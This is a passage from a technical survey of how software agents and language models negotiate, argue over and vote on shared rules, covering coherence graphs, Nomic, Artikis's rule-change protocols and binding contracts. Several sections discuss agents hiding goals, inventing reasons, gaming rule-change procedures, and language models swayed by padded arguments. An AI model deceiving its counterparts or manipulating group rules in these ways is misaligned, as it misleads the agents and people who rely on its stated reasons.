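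Sajja and Zimmermann ran the closest test of language models as negotiators, in which three leading models of mid-2026 bargained over supply contracts in plain English. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that follows their concession formula. When an offer falls short of its target, the program changes the offer at random until it is just good enough, much like a Nova agent without an ontology.

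The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15% of their contracts left at least one side worse off than if there had been no deal. The simple program tended to find better contracts, and its lead grew as prices and deliveries became less predictable. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Sajja and Zimmermann plotted its best results over many different minimum targets.

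The models also left out clauses for when something went wrong, such as a lower payment after a missed delivery, unless their instructions encouraged them to include some. By default, then, the freedom to write any condition or penalty in English was of little use to them. Even the clauses they added when encouraged did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep. Giving a language model a list of parts to consider, as Nova does, might make it propose more conditions, but it would still have to work out which were worth having.

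A language model could also translate between English and a formal notation, so that an agent could calculate with rules that people have written. *AgentODRL* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that turn plain-English policies into a standard language for data-sharing rules, and includes 770 policies to convert. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says that the general problem of turning written norms into structures that machines can reason about is still open.

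In Nova, an agent has to infer the other side's priorities from its offers. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that agents could disclose their most important values and explain why an offer is unacceptable. The hospital could then tell the agency that it objects to the number of people with access, and the agency could immediately narrow the subject instead of trying out conditions. But an agent might lie about its values to get a better deal, and *Full-Stack Alignment* leaves open how a protocol could prevent this.

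## Giving reasons for and against a rule

An agent that gives a reason for rejecting a rule gives the other side something to dispute. If the hospital objects that too many officials would have access to patients' records, the agency can argue that the number is already small instead of changing its rule.

Van Veenen and Prakken extend their car sale example to show how this works. After Paul rejects the Peugeot, Olga asks why. Paul replies that French cars are unsafe, and cites a car magazine. Olga objects that the magazine is German and that German car magazines are usually biased against French cars. Paul answers that this one has a high reputation, but he cannot support this claim when Olga asks him to, so he withdraws his objection to French cars. Olga can now offer him another French car. If Paul had successfully defended his reason, she could not have done so, because every offer must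 be consistent with the commitments of both sides.

Van Veenen and Prakken prove that reasons never increase the maximum number of negotiation moves needed to reach a particular deal, and sometimes reduce it. However, they count only moves such as offers and rejections, not arguments. The dispute over French cars takes 15 messages, whereas the whole sale took seven without it. The dispute could also go on forever, since Olga can keep asking Paul to justify his latest answer. Such a long exchange is a lot for one car sale, but it may be worthwhile for a rule that will apply for years.

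### From a goal to a proposal

In the car sale, a reason can rule out an offer, but the outcome still depends on one side accepting what the other offers. Joseph and Prakken, in *Coherence-Driven Argumentation to Norm Consensus*, let the reasons help determine the outcome. Their protocol, from 2009, is for two agents that have to regulate something for a whole community. Every move has the form

Φ since Γ,

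where Φ is a rule, a goal or a belief, and Γ is the set of reasons for it.

An agent builds a proposal from a social goal, something it considers good for the community, and a belief about how to achieve it. If it wants ψ and believes φ → ψ, it can propose a rule that requires φ. If it believes φ → ¬ψ, it can propose a rule against φ, and this proposal serves as an objection to any rule that requires φ. Two rules that achieve the same goal count as rivals even if the community could follow both, because Joseph and Prakken want to leave its members as much freedom as possible.

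### Measuring coherence

The agents choose between rival rules by measuring how well the statements in the debate fit together. They use a coherence graph, in which each point is a statement and each link has a nonzero weight between −1 and 1. Two linked statements support each other if the weight is positive and conflict if it is negative.

The agents then divide the statements into those they accept and those they reject. This division, called a partition, satisfies a positive link if it puts both statements on the same side, and a negative link if it separates them. Its strength is

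σ = (sum of the weights of the satisfied links, ignoring minus signs) / (number of links).

The coherence of the graph is the highest strength that any partition achieves.

Joseph, Sierra and colleagues (2009), in *Deductive coherence and norm adoption*, give a small graph with the statements p, q, ¬q and p → q. Let p be "everyone gets only one reply" and q be "discussions stay short". The weights depend on how many other statements a deduction needs. Deducing q from p takes one more statement, p → q, so the link between p and q has a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The statements q and ¬q contradict each other without any help, so their link has a weight of −1/(0 + 1) = −1. The table shows how much each link adds to the total under three of the possible partitions:

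| Link | Weight | Accept p → q and p | Accept p → q and ¬q | Accept p → q, p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p → q and q | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p → q and p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| q and ¬q | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p and ¬q | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p → q and ¬q | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Strength (total / 6) | | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

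Accepting p → q, p and q satisfies every link, so no partition can score higher than 0.58. This result is odd because Joseph and colleagues start from an agent that holds only p → q and ¬q. By ordinary logic, the agent should conclude that p is false, since discussions are long and so it cannot be true that everyone gets only one reply. That partition scores 0.33. To get the best score, the agent has to give up its belief that discussions are long and believe, without evidence, that everyone gets only one reply. Joseph and colleagues want agents to be able to revise any belief for the sake of coherence, but in a debate about whether a rule works, this could lead an agent to reject a known fact in favour of a more coherent account.

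Swapping the accepted and rejected statements never changes the strength, because a link depends only on whether its two statements are on the same side. So accepting only ¬q also scores 0.58. Joseph and colleagues suggest ways to break such ties, such as preferring the side with more statements or the side with the more obvious ones.

### The joint graph

In Joseph and Prakken's protocol, the agents build a joint coherence graph. It starts empty, and each move adds its conclusion and reasons. Each agent also uses a private graph, which can include secret goals, to decide what to say.

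An agent's position is the strongest partition of the joint graph that accepts its own proposals. Each move must strengthen the speaker's position, unless the speaker is making its first proposal for a goal or repeating a rule the other agent proposed. The turn passes to the other agent once the speaker's position is the more coherent of the two. The debate ends in agreement when the agents have addressed every goal they started with and their positions contain the same rules.

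In the example, agents A and B discuss how often people on a discussion forum may reply to one another. The agents want discussions to be short and fair, to cover the relevant material and to contain good contributions.

| Move | Agent | Rule | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | replies at the moderator's discretion | keeps discussions short and is fair |
| 2 | B | one reply each | keeps discussions short and encourages good contributions |
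| 3 | A | not one reply each | discussions would cover less |
| 4 | B | replies at the moderator's discretion | keeps discussions short and is fair |

B also has a secret goal of not becoming a moderator. In its private graph, this goal supports a rule against leaving the replying to the moderator, but B never proposes that rule. In public it argues only that one reply each would be good for the forum.

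B gives up its rule after move 3 because, in its private graph, "one reply each" now conflicts with A's objection as well as A's original rule. In the most coherent partition, B rejects "one reply each", its secret goal and the goal of encouraging good contributions. B therefore gives up its secret goal instead of just keeping quiet about it. This is fairly easy in the example because the weight of the secret goal falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after A's first move, although A has given no argument against it. If B had cared more about avoiding the job, it might have kept its rule, and A would not have known why.

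The formal definitions do not work quite as Joseph and Prakken intend. As long as each agent has proposed only one rule to promote its goals, their positions always tie. If A's strongest partition rejects B's rule, swapping its two sides gives an equally strong partition that accepts B's rule. If it accepts both rules, it already counts as a possible position for B. B can therefore always match A, and by the same argument A can always match B. The agents still alternate turns, but neither can get ahead by giving better reasons. The protocol would need to apply a tie-breaking rule to the joint graph.

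Dividing by the number of links also means that weak arguments for a rule can weaken the speaker's position, although Joseph and Prakken expect additional arguments to improve it. If a position has a strength of 0.5, adding a sound argument whose links have weights of 0.3 will lower that strength, so the speaker may not be allowed to make the argument. Neither agent in the forum debate proposes a rule that would improve coverage, so the debate does not meet the definition of agreement either.

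### Arguing about the expert

*Norm Emergency through Argumentation* (Heras, Criado and colleagues, 2009) describes a dialogue game in which the reasons mostly concern the agent that recommends the rules. The initiator, an agent that is setting up an organisation, asks assistant agents to recommend a set of rules. An assistant can propose a set, ask for more details or decline. The initiator can accept the proposal, reject it or ask why the assistant made it. If asked for a reason, the assistant must give one or withdraw. Its reason is a list of features, such as the number of members or who can expel them, that the new organisation shares with the kind of problem the proposed rules have solved before.

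The initiator can then question the assistant's expertise or reliability, or point out that an equally expert assistant recommends something else. These attacks come from a standard list of six questions about arguments from expert opinion. Heras and colleagues drop the other three by assuming that assistants are honest, rational and familiar with the field.

After trying the rules, the initiator rates them as useful (1), useless (0) or inappropriate (−1). Its confidence in an assistant is the average of these ratings. If three recommendations were useful, one was useless and one was inappropriate, its confidence would be (3 + 0 − 1)/5 = 0.4. An assistant's expertise is the average confidence of all the agents that count it as a friend. Expertise doesn't depend on the number of friends, so an assistant with one friend whose confidence is 1 outranks an assistant with fifty friends whose average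 confidence is 0.9.

In their example, the initiator asks assistants X and Y. X has no suitable rules, so it forwards the request to its friend Z, which recommends a set. Y recommends a different set. Y has more expertise than X, so the initiator challenges X with Y's recommendation. X replies that its recommendation came from Z, whose expertise is higher than Y's. The initiator then challenges Y, which has no answer and withdraws. The initiator adopts Z's rules.

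Heras and colleagues don't say what either set of rules contains, and the attacks and rebuttals would be the same if Y and Z had swapped recommendations. They report no measurements, so the example shows only that the moves fit together. The example also leaves out the members of the new organisation, who have to follow the rules without having a say in choosing them.

### Public reasons or bare assent

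Joseph and Prakken argue that agents should give public reasons for a rule that binds a whole community. In a private bargain, each side looks after itself and needs only arguments that get the other side to agree. The two forum agents, however, are deciding for everyone who uses the forum. The other users have not agreed to anything, but they can examine the reasons if these are public. Public reasons also help if circumstances change. For example, if the moderator turns out to favour friends, anyone can see that one of the reasons for the rule no longer holds.

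The argument seems right for the forum, but it is weaker when everyone bound by a rule takes part in the bargaining. Two agents that share a computer can each judge whether a rule about memory suits them, and each can refuse it, so they may have little to gain from explaining their reasons.

Hidden motives weaken the argument but do not defeat it. B could not object to moderators by saying that it did not want to be one, so it had to find a rule with some benefit for the forum. But the joint graph contains only what the agents choose to say. B's rule failed because A knew that the rule would reduce coverage and had no reason to hide this. If both agents had wanted to avoid moderating, neither would have had much reason to mention the reduced coverage.

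Invented reasons are harder to deal with. B could have claimed to be certain that one reply each encourages good contributions, and the joint graph would have recorded the claim at full strength. A could have argued the opposite, but the protocol has no way to check which of them was right. In the other two protocols, an agent that invents reasons can at least lose something by it. If Paul only pretends to think that French cars are unsafe and defends the claim successfully, Olga can no longer offer him a French car, even one that he would have liked. In the game of Heras and colleagues, an assistant that invents reasons for bad rules loses standing once the initiator has tried the rules. Loss of standing seems the more useful check because it depends on whether the rules work.

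Even honest public agreement doesn't guarantee that an agent privately accepts the rule. Joseph and Prakken leave open the conditions under which it would.

### Large debates and large groups

Each additional statement doubles the number of possible partitions. Four statements have 2^4 = 16, the 12 statements in the forum debate have 4,096, and 40 statements would have about a trillion. *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, by Criado, Black and Luck, notes that finding the best partition is NP-complete and lists several faster methods that find a good one. One of these, based on a neural network, has handled more than 400 statements with over 10,000 links. Another is guaranteed to reach at least 0.878 of the highest possible strength.

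An approximate answer may be good enough for an agent's private decisions, but it could change the result when the protocol compares two positions. If A's position had a true strength of 0.50 and B's 0.46, an approximate search could score A's at 0.44 and wrongly put B ahead.

Joseph and Prakken's protocol also covers only two agents. With a third, it would need to specify who speaks next and whether a single dissenter can prevent agreement. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) offers a possible starting point. It uses formal models of argument to measure partial agreement, so that a group can commit to a decision without full consensus. Its measures include the minimum, mean and median agreement. If three agents agree with a rule to degrees of 1, 1 and 0.25, the median is 1, the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.25, so a group that used the median would ignore the dissenter. Kampik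 and Nieves also study how new information changes the degree of agreement, which matters for a rule that the group intends to keep.

### Whether reasons persuade language models

These protocols assume that agents respond to what an argument means, but language models also respond to its length. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model try to change another's answer to a quiz question or its stance on a matter of opinion. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, succeeded 46.3% of the time when they sent only their argument and 65.8% when they also sent their thinking. Adding meaningless padding of the same length instead of the thinking raised the rate from 46.3% to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%.

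The content still made some difference, because another model's thinking about the same question reduced the rate to 32.4%. Models that reasoned before replying were also harder to talk out of correct answers. A protocol could prevent the easiest of these tricks by limiting the length of reasons and banning repetition, much as Joseph and Prakken ban repeated moves.

Models are also harder to persuade when the proposed answer is far from their own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them an argument for a different answer. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards an answer one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. The quality of the arguments did not explain the difference. If the same holds for rules, an agent would do better to argue for a series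 of small revisions than for its ideal rule. Wang and Koch also found that the more capable models resisted a majority of their peers but gave way when every peer disagreed with them, so a single supporter may help an agent to keep defending an unpopular rule.

Some models rarely change their verdicts in a debate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a GPT model changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with a Claude model, which changed its own in 28.2%. Against a Gemini model, the figures were 0.6% for GPT and 41.2% for Gemini. Between such agents, the choice of rule could depend more on which model resists changing its verdict than on which has the better reasons. Debate can also shift a whole group's judgment. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that, after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more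 approving of breaking moral rules for the greater good than a single model was.

Rehm came closest to testing whether reasons change which rules agents accept. In the simulated fishery, agents voted on a law that would permanently remove one named member. Rehm kept the law the same but added one of eleven notes to the ballot, or none. Eight models cast 5,760 votes in all. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points with a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, though the law provided for none of these. It fell by only 10 points with a note that the removed agent would not survive. A note that the lake could not feed everyone made little difference. A note about duty to the community increased agents' willingness to be removed themselves by about 36 points, but increased willingness to remove another agent by only 6.

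Reasons can therefore change how agents vote on a fixed rule, at least when they come from the experimenter, whom the agents had no cause to distrust. The reasons agents give for their own votes may be less informative. *NomicLaw* (2025) describes the justifications that language models write for their votes as relatively formulaic. In Rehm's experiment, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of the ballots whichever note they had read, so these reports would not have shown how they were going to vote.

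## Voting on rules and changing how rules are made

When reasons do not settle a disagreement, a group that needs everyone's consent has to keep its existing rule. Larger groups are more likely to end up in this position. Suppose each agent has a 95% chance of finding a proposed rule acceptable, whatever the others think. Ten agents would all accept the rule about 60% of the time, but a hundred would all accept it only 0.6% of the time. Under a majority vote, the hundred would almost certainly adopt it.

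A drawback of voting is that it binds the agents that lose. They have not accepted the rule, so the group depends more on sanctions to make them comply. A vote also gives power to whoever decides the order of the questions.

### A circle of majorities

Suppose agents A, B and C share a machine and are choosing between three rules for who uses it next: a queue, in which the agent that asked first goes next; a lottery, which picks an agent at random; and a rota, which gives them fixed turns.

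| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | queue | lottery | rota |
| B | lottery | rota | queue |
| C | rota | queue | lottery |

A and C prefer the queue to the lottery, A and B prefer the lottery to the rota, and B and C prefer the rota to the queue. Each rule therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the agents vote on two rules and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins:

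| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| queue or lottery | queue | queue or rota | rota |
| lottery or rota | lottery | lottery or queue | queue |
| rota or queue | rota | rota or lottery | lottery |

An agent that sets the agenda can get its favourite rule by putting it to the vote last, as long as the others vote honestly. In the first row, the rota, A's last choice, wins if everyone votes honestly. If A votes for the lottery in the first round, the lottery wins that round and then beats the rota. A then gets its second choice, and C, which benefited from the agenda, gets its last choice.

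Under unanimity, the agents would keep whichever rule was in force, because every change makes one of them worse off. If a majority can change the rule at any time, the agents could cycle through the rules forever.

### Rules that agents can change while the system runs

Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, describes a procedure for changing rules within limits. The lowest level is an object protocol, which covers the agents' ordinary business. In his example, agents called subjects share a resource such as a processor, and a chair gives one subject at a time exclusive use of it. The subjects vote on changing the rules for sharing in a meta-protocol one level up. They vote on how large a majority this requires in a second meta-protocol, above the first. The agents cannot change the top level.

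The designer fixes most of the sharing rules but leaves three choices open:

- The chair can choose the next subject in order of request, at random, by the type of use requested, or with priority for subjects that have no sanctions against them.
- The same subject can have the processor at most three, six or nine times in a row.
- The subject can use the processor for anything, or only for the use stated in its request.

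These choices allow 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete sets of rules. To replace one set with another, the agents follow these steps:

1. A subject proposes a new set of rules.
2. Another subject seconds the proposal, which otherwise lapses.
3. If nobody objects, the new rules take effect without a vote.
4. If somebody objects, the proposer and the objector argue, and then the subjects vote.
5. If enough of them vote in favour, the chair declares the proposal carried, and this declaration puts the new rules into force.

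The chair cannot propose changes, and subjects with sanctions against them cannot vote.

Artikis separates the power to make a proposal from permission to make it. Artikis and Sergot illustrate the difference in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* with a priest whose church forbids him to marry a certain couple. If he marries them anyway, the marriage is valid, but the church may punish him. Likewise, if an agent has the power to make a proposal but not the permission, the proposal goes ahead and the agent risks a sanction. If the agent lacks the power, the proposal has no effect.

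In the example, no subject has the power to propose rules that give priority to certain uses but let the chosen subject use the processor for anything, because a subject could then state a favoured use and do something else. This restriction excludes three of the 24 sets, one for each limit on consecutive turns.

Permission depends partly on how far the proposed rules are from the present ones. The designer numbers the options and chooses a way of measuring distance. Suppose the four ways of choosing a subject are numbered 0 to 3 in the order listed above, the three limits 0 to 2, and the two rules about use 0 and 1. The present rules are (0, 0, 0), and a subject wants (2, 1, 1), which would give priority by type of use, allow six turns in a row and hold subjects to their stated use. Adding the differences gives a distance of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the maximum distance per step is 2, the group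 needs at least two steps, for example through (0, 1, 1).

The maximum distance slows change, but the group can still move far from its original rule through a series of small steps. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, since a lottery is not naturally closer to a queue than to any other method. With the numbers above, replacing the queue with a lottery is a step of 1. If the designer had given the lottery the number 3, the same change would exceed the maximum. Whoever numbers the options therefore has much control over which changes count as gradual.

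Artikis adds a test of expected utility, which could depend on how long subjects wait for the processor. The expected utility of the new rules must either reach a minimum or exceed that of the present rules. If the present rules fall below the minimum, any agent that is permitted to propose a better set must do so. Badly chosen limits could forbid almost every change, so Artikis recommends checking them beforehand with a program that reasons about the rules.

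### One change from proposal to effect

Artikis works through an example with six subjects. At the start, the chair chooses subjects in order of request. Changing the sharing rules takes 75% of the votes, and so does changing the majority needed to change them. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 ask for the processor, in that order. Subjects 3 and 5 want a lottery, which might give them the processor sooner, but first they try to lower the required majority.

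| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14–17 | Subject 3 proposes that a simple majority should be enough to change the sharing rules. Subject 1 objects and subject 5 seconds. |
| 28–31 | Five subjects vote for the proposal and subject 1 votes against. The chair declares it carried with 83%. |
| 35–39 | Subject 5 proposes a lottery. Subject 3 seconds and subject 2 objects. |
| 51–54 | Subjects 3, 4 and 6 vote for the lottery, and subjects 1 and 2 vote against. The chair declares it carried with 60%. |
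| 58 | The chair gives the processor to subject 3. |

Subject 5 does not vote on its own proposal, the lottery, because it lost its vote as a sanction for making a forbidden proposal. The proposal was forbidden because the lottery has a lower expected utility than the queue and falls below the minimum. Even with subject 5's vote, the lottery would have had only four votes out of six, or 67%, so the earlier change to the required majority decided the result. Subject 2 had voted for that change and lost its place in the queue because of it.

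The sanction did not protect the group, because subject 5 could do without its vote. The designer could stop harmful changes by making the utility test a condition for the power to propose, but then the agents could not overrule the test if its estimates were wrong. The new rules fall below the minimum, so any subject permitted to propose a better set now has a duty to do so.

Artikis chose the agents' moves himself and used a program to work out their consequences. The example therefore shows that the procedure works as specified, but not how often self-interested agents would exploit it.

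### Nomic

Artikis's agents choose from sets of rules that a designer listed in advance. In *Nomic*, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber, players can write new rules, including rules about changing the rules. On each turn, a player proposes a change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die and adds the number to their score. The first player to reach 100 points wins.

The game starts with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 mutable ones. The players can change an immutable rule, but they must first vote unanimously to make it mutable. If an immutable rule conflicts with a mutable one, the immutable rule prevails. Suber considers this priority essential, because otherwise a simple majority could override an immutable rule by passing a mutable one that contradicted it.

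When two mutable rules conflict, the one with the lower number normally prevails. An amended rule takes the number of the proposal that amended it, so each amendment ranks it below all the older rules. A player could therefore weaken a rule by proposing a harmless change to its wording.

Rule changes need a unanimous vote for the first two rounds and a simple majority after that, unless the players have amended this rule. Under majority voting, players who vote against a successful proposal receive 10 points each, almost three times the average throw of the die. The points compensate the minority, but they also encourage players to vote against a rule they like if they expect it to pass anyway. If too many players do this, the proposal fails and its proposer loses 10 points.

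The players can also deadlock the game. Suppose they adopt a rule that nobody may throw the die until the next player's turn is over. The rule takes effect immediately, so its proposer cannot finish the turn and the next player cannot begin. Under the initial rules, if play becomes impossible, the first player unable to complete a turn wins, so the proposer wins.

An opponent could argue that the new rule is void because, under an immutable rule, players may not ban all further rule changes. The player who moved before the proposer judges the dispute, and only a unanimous vote of the other players can overrule the decision. In Softmax's *Nomic Fable*, a league where AI players compete at Nomic, a language model acts as judge and applies the whole rulebook every turn.

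Nomic is based on Suber's idea that any system with modifiable rules could end up with rules that are paradoxical, contradictory or incomplete. In *Reasoning and Reflection in the Game of Nomic*, Holland, Pitt and colleagues (2013) investigated this idea by building software agents that play the game. The agents considered the current rules, the other players and the projected outcome of each change. With different strategies, they could make decisions that served their own aims within the game. The work was preliminary, and Holland and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet test Suber's idea fully. It remains unclear how often such agents would reach a deadlock. In *Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies*, Romero has since had groups of language models play Nomic, and found that larger models did not consistently adapt better as a group.

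### Requests, synthesizers and the Oracle

Every player in Nomic must draft rules, whereas Morris-Martin and colleagues leave the drafting to specialised agents called synthesizers. Each participant is assigned to a synthesizer, which knows the system's purpose and can observe everything its own participants do.

A participant sends its synthesizer a request that describes the situation and gives a reason for the change, such as finding that breaking a certain rule is repeatedly the rational choice. It can also suggest a rule if it can write one. The synthesizer takes requests one at a time and can turn down those that do not merit action. Otherwise it drafts a rule and defends it before the other synthesizers, which may persuade it to revise the draft. The synthesizers then decide on the rule by consensus, vote or another method agreed in advance.

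The "Oracle", a mechanism with access to the state of the whole system, makes the final decision. It can be a program, or it can require human approval where a bad rule might do great harm. If the Oracle approves the rule, the synthesizers inform the participants, and each decides whether to adopt it.

Suppose an agent on a shared machine complains that the ban on overlapping large jobs makes it wait at night, when there is memory to spare. Its synthesizer drafts a night-time exception. Another synthesizer objects because its participants run backups at two in the morning, and the two synthesizers agree on an exception that ends at one. The Oracle might still reject this if it knew that the machine was about to lose half its memory.

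Several checks should catch mistakes that a single drafter would miss. However, the participants neither vote on the rule nor see the discussion. Morris-Martin and colleagues considered letting them read it, but every participant would then have to be able to follow the arguments. Their framework is based partly on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should take part in making them, but a right to send requests is a rather weak form of taking part. The participants are protected mainly after a rule is adopted, because the system may reconsider it if a large share of them break it.

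Morris-Martin and colleagues note that human approval can be difficult when the human and the system understand the system's goals differently, because they then need a further procedure to settle who is right. The researchers have not tested the framework in an experiment.

### Deliberation and standing contracts

All these procedures take time, which the agents may not have. *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a group agree at the start on a set of rules, called a social contract, to replace most of its later discussions.

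In their simulation, groups of agents ride "megabikes", which they pedal together towards boxes of energy. Each group has to decide which box to aim for, how to divide the energy and whom to expel. A contract narrows the options. One rule might require a box to be within 100 units and to have a payoff of at least 1.5 times its distance. With d for the distance and p for the payoff, this becomes

d − 100 ≤ 0

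1.5d − p ≤ 0

A box 60 units away with a payoff of 100 meets both conditions. At 80 units, a box with the same payoff fails the second condition, because 1.5 × 80 − 100 = 20. If only one box passes, the group has nothing left to discuss.

Scott and colleagues compare how many discussions deliberation and contracts require. For a game with i iterations, j rounds per iteration and k decisions per round, deliberation takes up to i × j × k discussions, while contracts take only i. With 100 iterations of 100 rounds and six decisions per round, that is up to 60,000 discussions against 100. These counts overstate the time saved, because negotiating a whole contract probably takes longer than discussing one decision.

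Scott and colleagues conclude that contracts perform better than deliberation, but their simulations did not compare the two. They leave that comparison for future work, in which they plan to measure agents' satisfaction by how often agents leave a megabike or expel others from it. Their evidence so far is the number of sessions, which does not show whether contracts lead to equally good decisions.

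The simulations compared a rule that agents could amend with one they could not. The rule initially limited agents to boxes within 1,000 units. When they could amend it, agents with less than half of their maximum energy proposed increasing the distance by 5% each turn, and the others proposed reducing it by 5%. With 2.5 boxes per agent, agents survived for about 80 rounds on average under the amendable rule and about 40 under the fixed one. With no boxes, they survived for about 20 rounds under either rule.

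The agents under the fixed rule used up the nearby boxes and could not go further for more, which is good evidence that a standing contract needs some way to change. But the experiment may make amendment look safer than it is, because no agent tried to change the rule to benefit itself at the others' expense.

### Entrenchment

The agents on the megabikes could repair their rule because they were free to amend it. In Artikis's example, subjects 3 and 5 used the same freedom to improve their chances against the agents ahead of them in the queue. A group can guard against such changes by entrenching its procedural rules, which means making them harder than other rules to change, or impossible.

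Suber defends entrenchment as protection against moments of weakness, when brief fanaticism could undo decades of work. Artikis and Sergot give further reasons for fixing rules before a system starts. Designers usually have more resources for solving problems than the agents will have later, and agents that know the rules in advance can plan accordingly. Agents can also use the rules to decide whether to join, though this is less useful if a majority can change the rules soon afterward.

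Pitt and Hart argue that no single set of rules appears to be best for every combination of population, social network and environment. If any of these changes, an entrenched rule may no longer help and could even become an obstacle.

A high voting threshold gives little protection if the threshold itself is easy to change. Suppose six agents need five votes to change the sharing rules, but only four to change that requirement. Four agents can then lower the requirement to four votes and use their new majority to change the sharing rules. Artikis's example avoided this gap by requiring 75% at both levels, but subject 2 gave up the protection by voting to lower the majority. If that change had needed unanimity, subject 1 could have blocked it, but any single agent could also have blocked the repair of a faulty voting procedure.

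Human legal systems can escape this problem. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, asks whether a constitution's amendment clause can authorise its own replacement. The jurist Alf Ross argued that it cannot, because the old clause would be a premise for a new clause that contradicts it. Suber accepts the contradiction, but points out that 47 of the 50 American states have changed their amendment clauses in this way. In his view, a legal change is valid if the people and institutions concerned treat it as valid, so a legal system can work despite such paradoxes, though not with a rule that nobody may ever change.

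Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes how New Mexico got around an entrenched rule. The state's constitution let the legislature propose amendments at any regular session, and only a special convention could change this provision. In 1964 the state used the ordinary procedure to amend a different article, restricting the legislature in even-numbered years to a list of business that did not include constitutional amendments. The attorney general concluded that this had changed the protected provision, although no convention had met. In 1970 the legislature broke the new limit by proposing eight amendments. The next attorney general thought these were out of order, but doubted that a court would strike them down if voters approved them.

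A program has no such discretion unless its designer provides it. If software checks every proposal against a protected rule, the agents cannot get around the rule by agreeing to ignore it. Entrenchment therefore protects members of an artificial system more reliably than citizens of a state, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. Artikis's agents would need their designer to change the top level, and the designer's interests might differ from theirs. Suber also warns that a program that only keeps the records for Nomic can settle questions that belong to the judge, because its programmer has to choose one reading of an ambiguous rule.

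It seems best to entrench only a few procedural rules, such as who may vote and the majority needed to change the voting procedure. Rules for sharing the resource should stay easier to amend, since they are more likely to need adjusting as conditions change. Even the entrenched rules could expire after a set time unless the agents renew them, much as Nomic's unanimity requirement lapses after two rounds. Expiry would limit how long one agent could block a repair, but the designer would have to specify what replaces an expired rule.

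How much protection members need also depends on whether they can leave. A Nomic player can always forfeit the game rather than accept a penalty, and an agent on a megabike can look for another group. An agent whose jobs run on only one machine has to accept whatever rules the others adopt, so it has more to lose if a majority can take away its vote.

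## Learning agents that offer each other binding contracts

Learning agents start with no strategy for bargaining. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. If a designer adds "propose" and "accept" to the list of actions, the agent can learn to bargain the same way it learns to move around.

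Most experiments of this kind use binding contracts, which the environment carries out so that no party can evade them. Because compliance is guaranteed, the experiments can test whether selfish agents will find and accept a good rule by themselves.

### A payment that changes the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's reward first:

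| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which any agent that defects pays the other 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

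| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2.5 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2.5 instead of 1. Both agents therefore cooperate, because cooperating yields more whatever the other does. Quasi-stability would only require it to yield more against an agent that keeps the rule. Both agents also have a reason to sign, since each expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

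Any payment above 2 would make cooperation the better choice for both agents. With a payment of 1.5, an agent would earn 3.5 by defecting against a cooperator and 1.5 by cooperating with a defector. Each agent would then want to do the opposite of the other, and together they would earn 5 instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated. A payment below 1 would not change either agent's choice.

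### One offer and one vote

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extend this idea to Markov games, in which the agents' actions and the current state determine both their rewards and the chances of each possible next state. Their contract-augmented game adds a short negotiation at the start:

1. One particular agent proposes a contract.
2. All the agents accept or reject it at the same time.
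3. If they all accept, the contract applies for the rest of the game. Otherwise they play the original game.

A contract θ gives each agent a transfer for every state s and every combination of actions a. The transfers add up to zero, so the contract moves reward between agents without creating any. Agent i's reward becomes

Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a).

The contract can also include a payment on signing.

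Unlike the four-move protocol, this game does not allow counterproposals. Agents also cannot break a contract, because it leaves them free to take any action and only changes what they earn by it. Violation rules needed a second arrow for the sanction, but here a single arrow leads from the act to the payment, so nobody has to decide whether the act was a breach.

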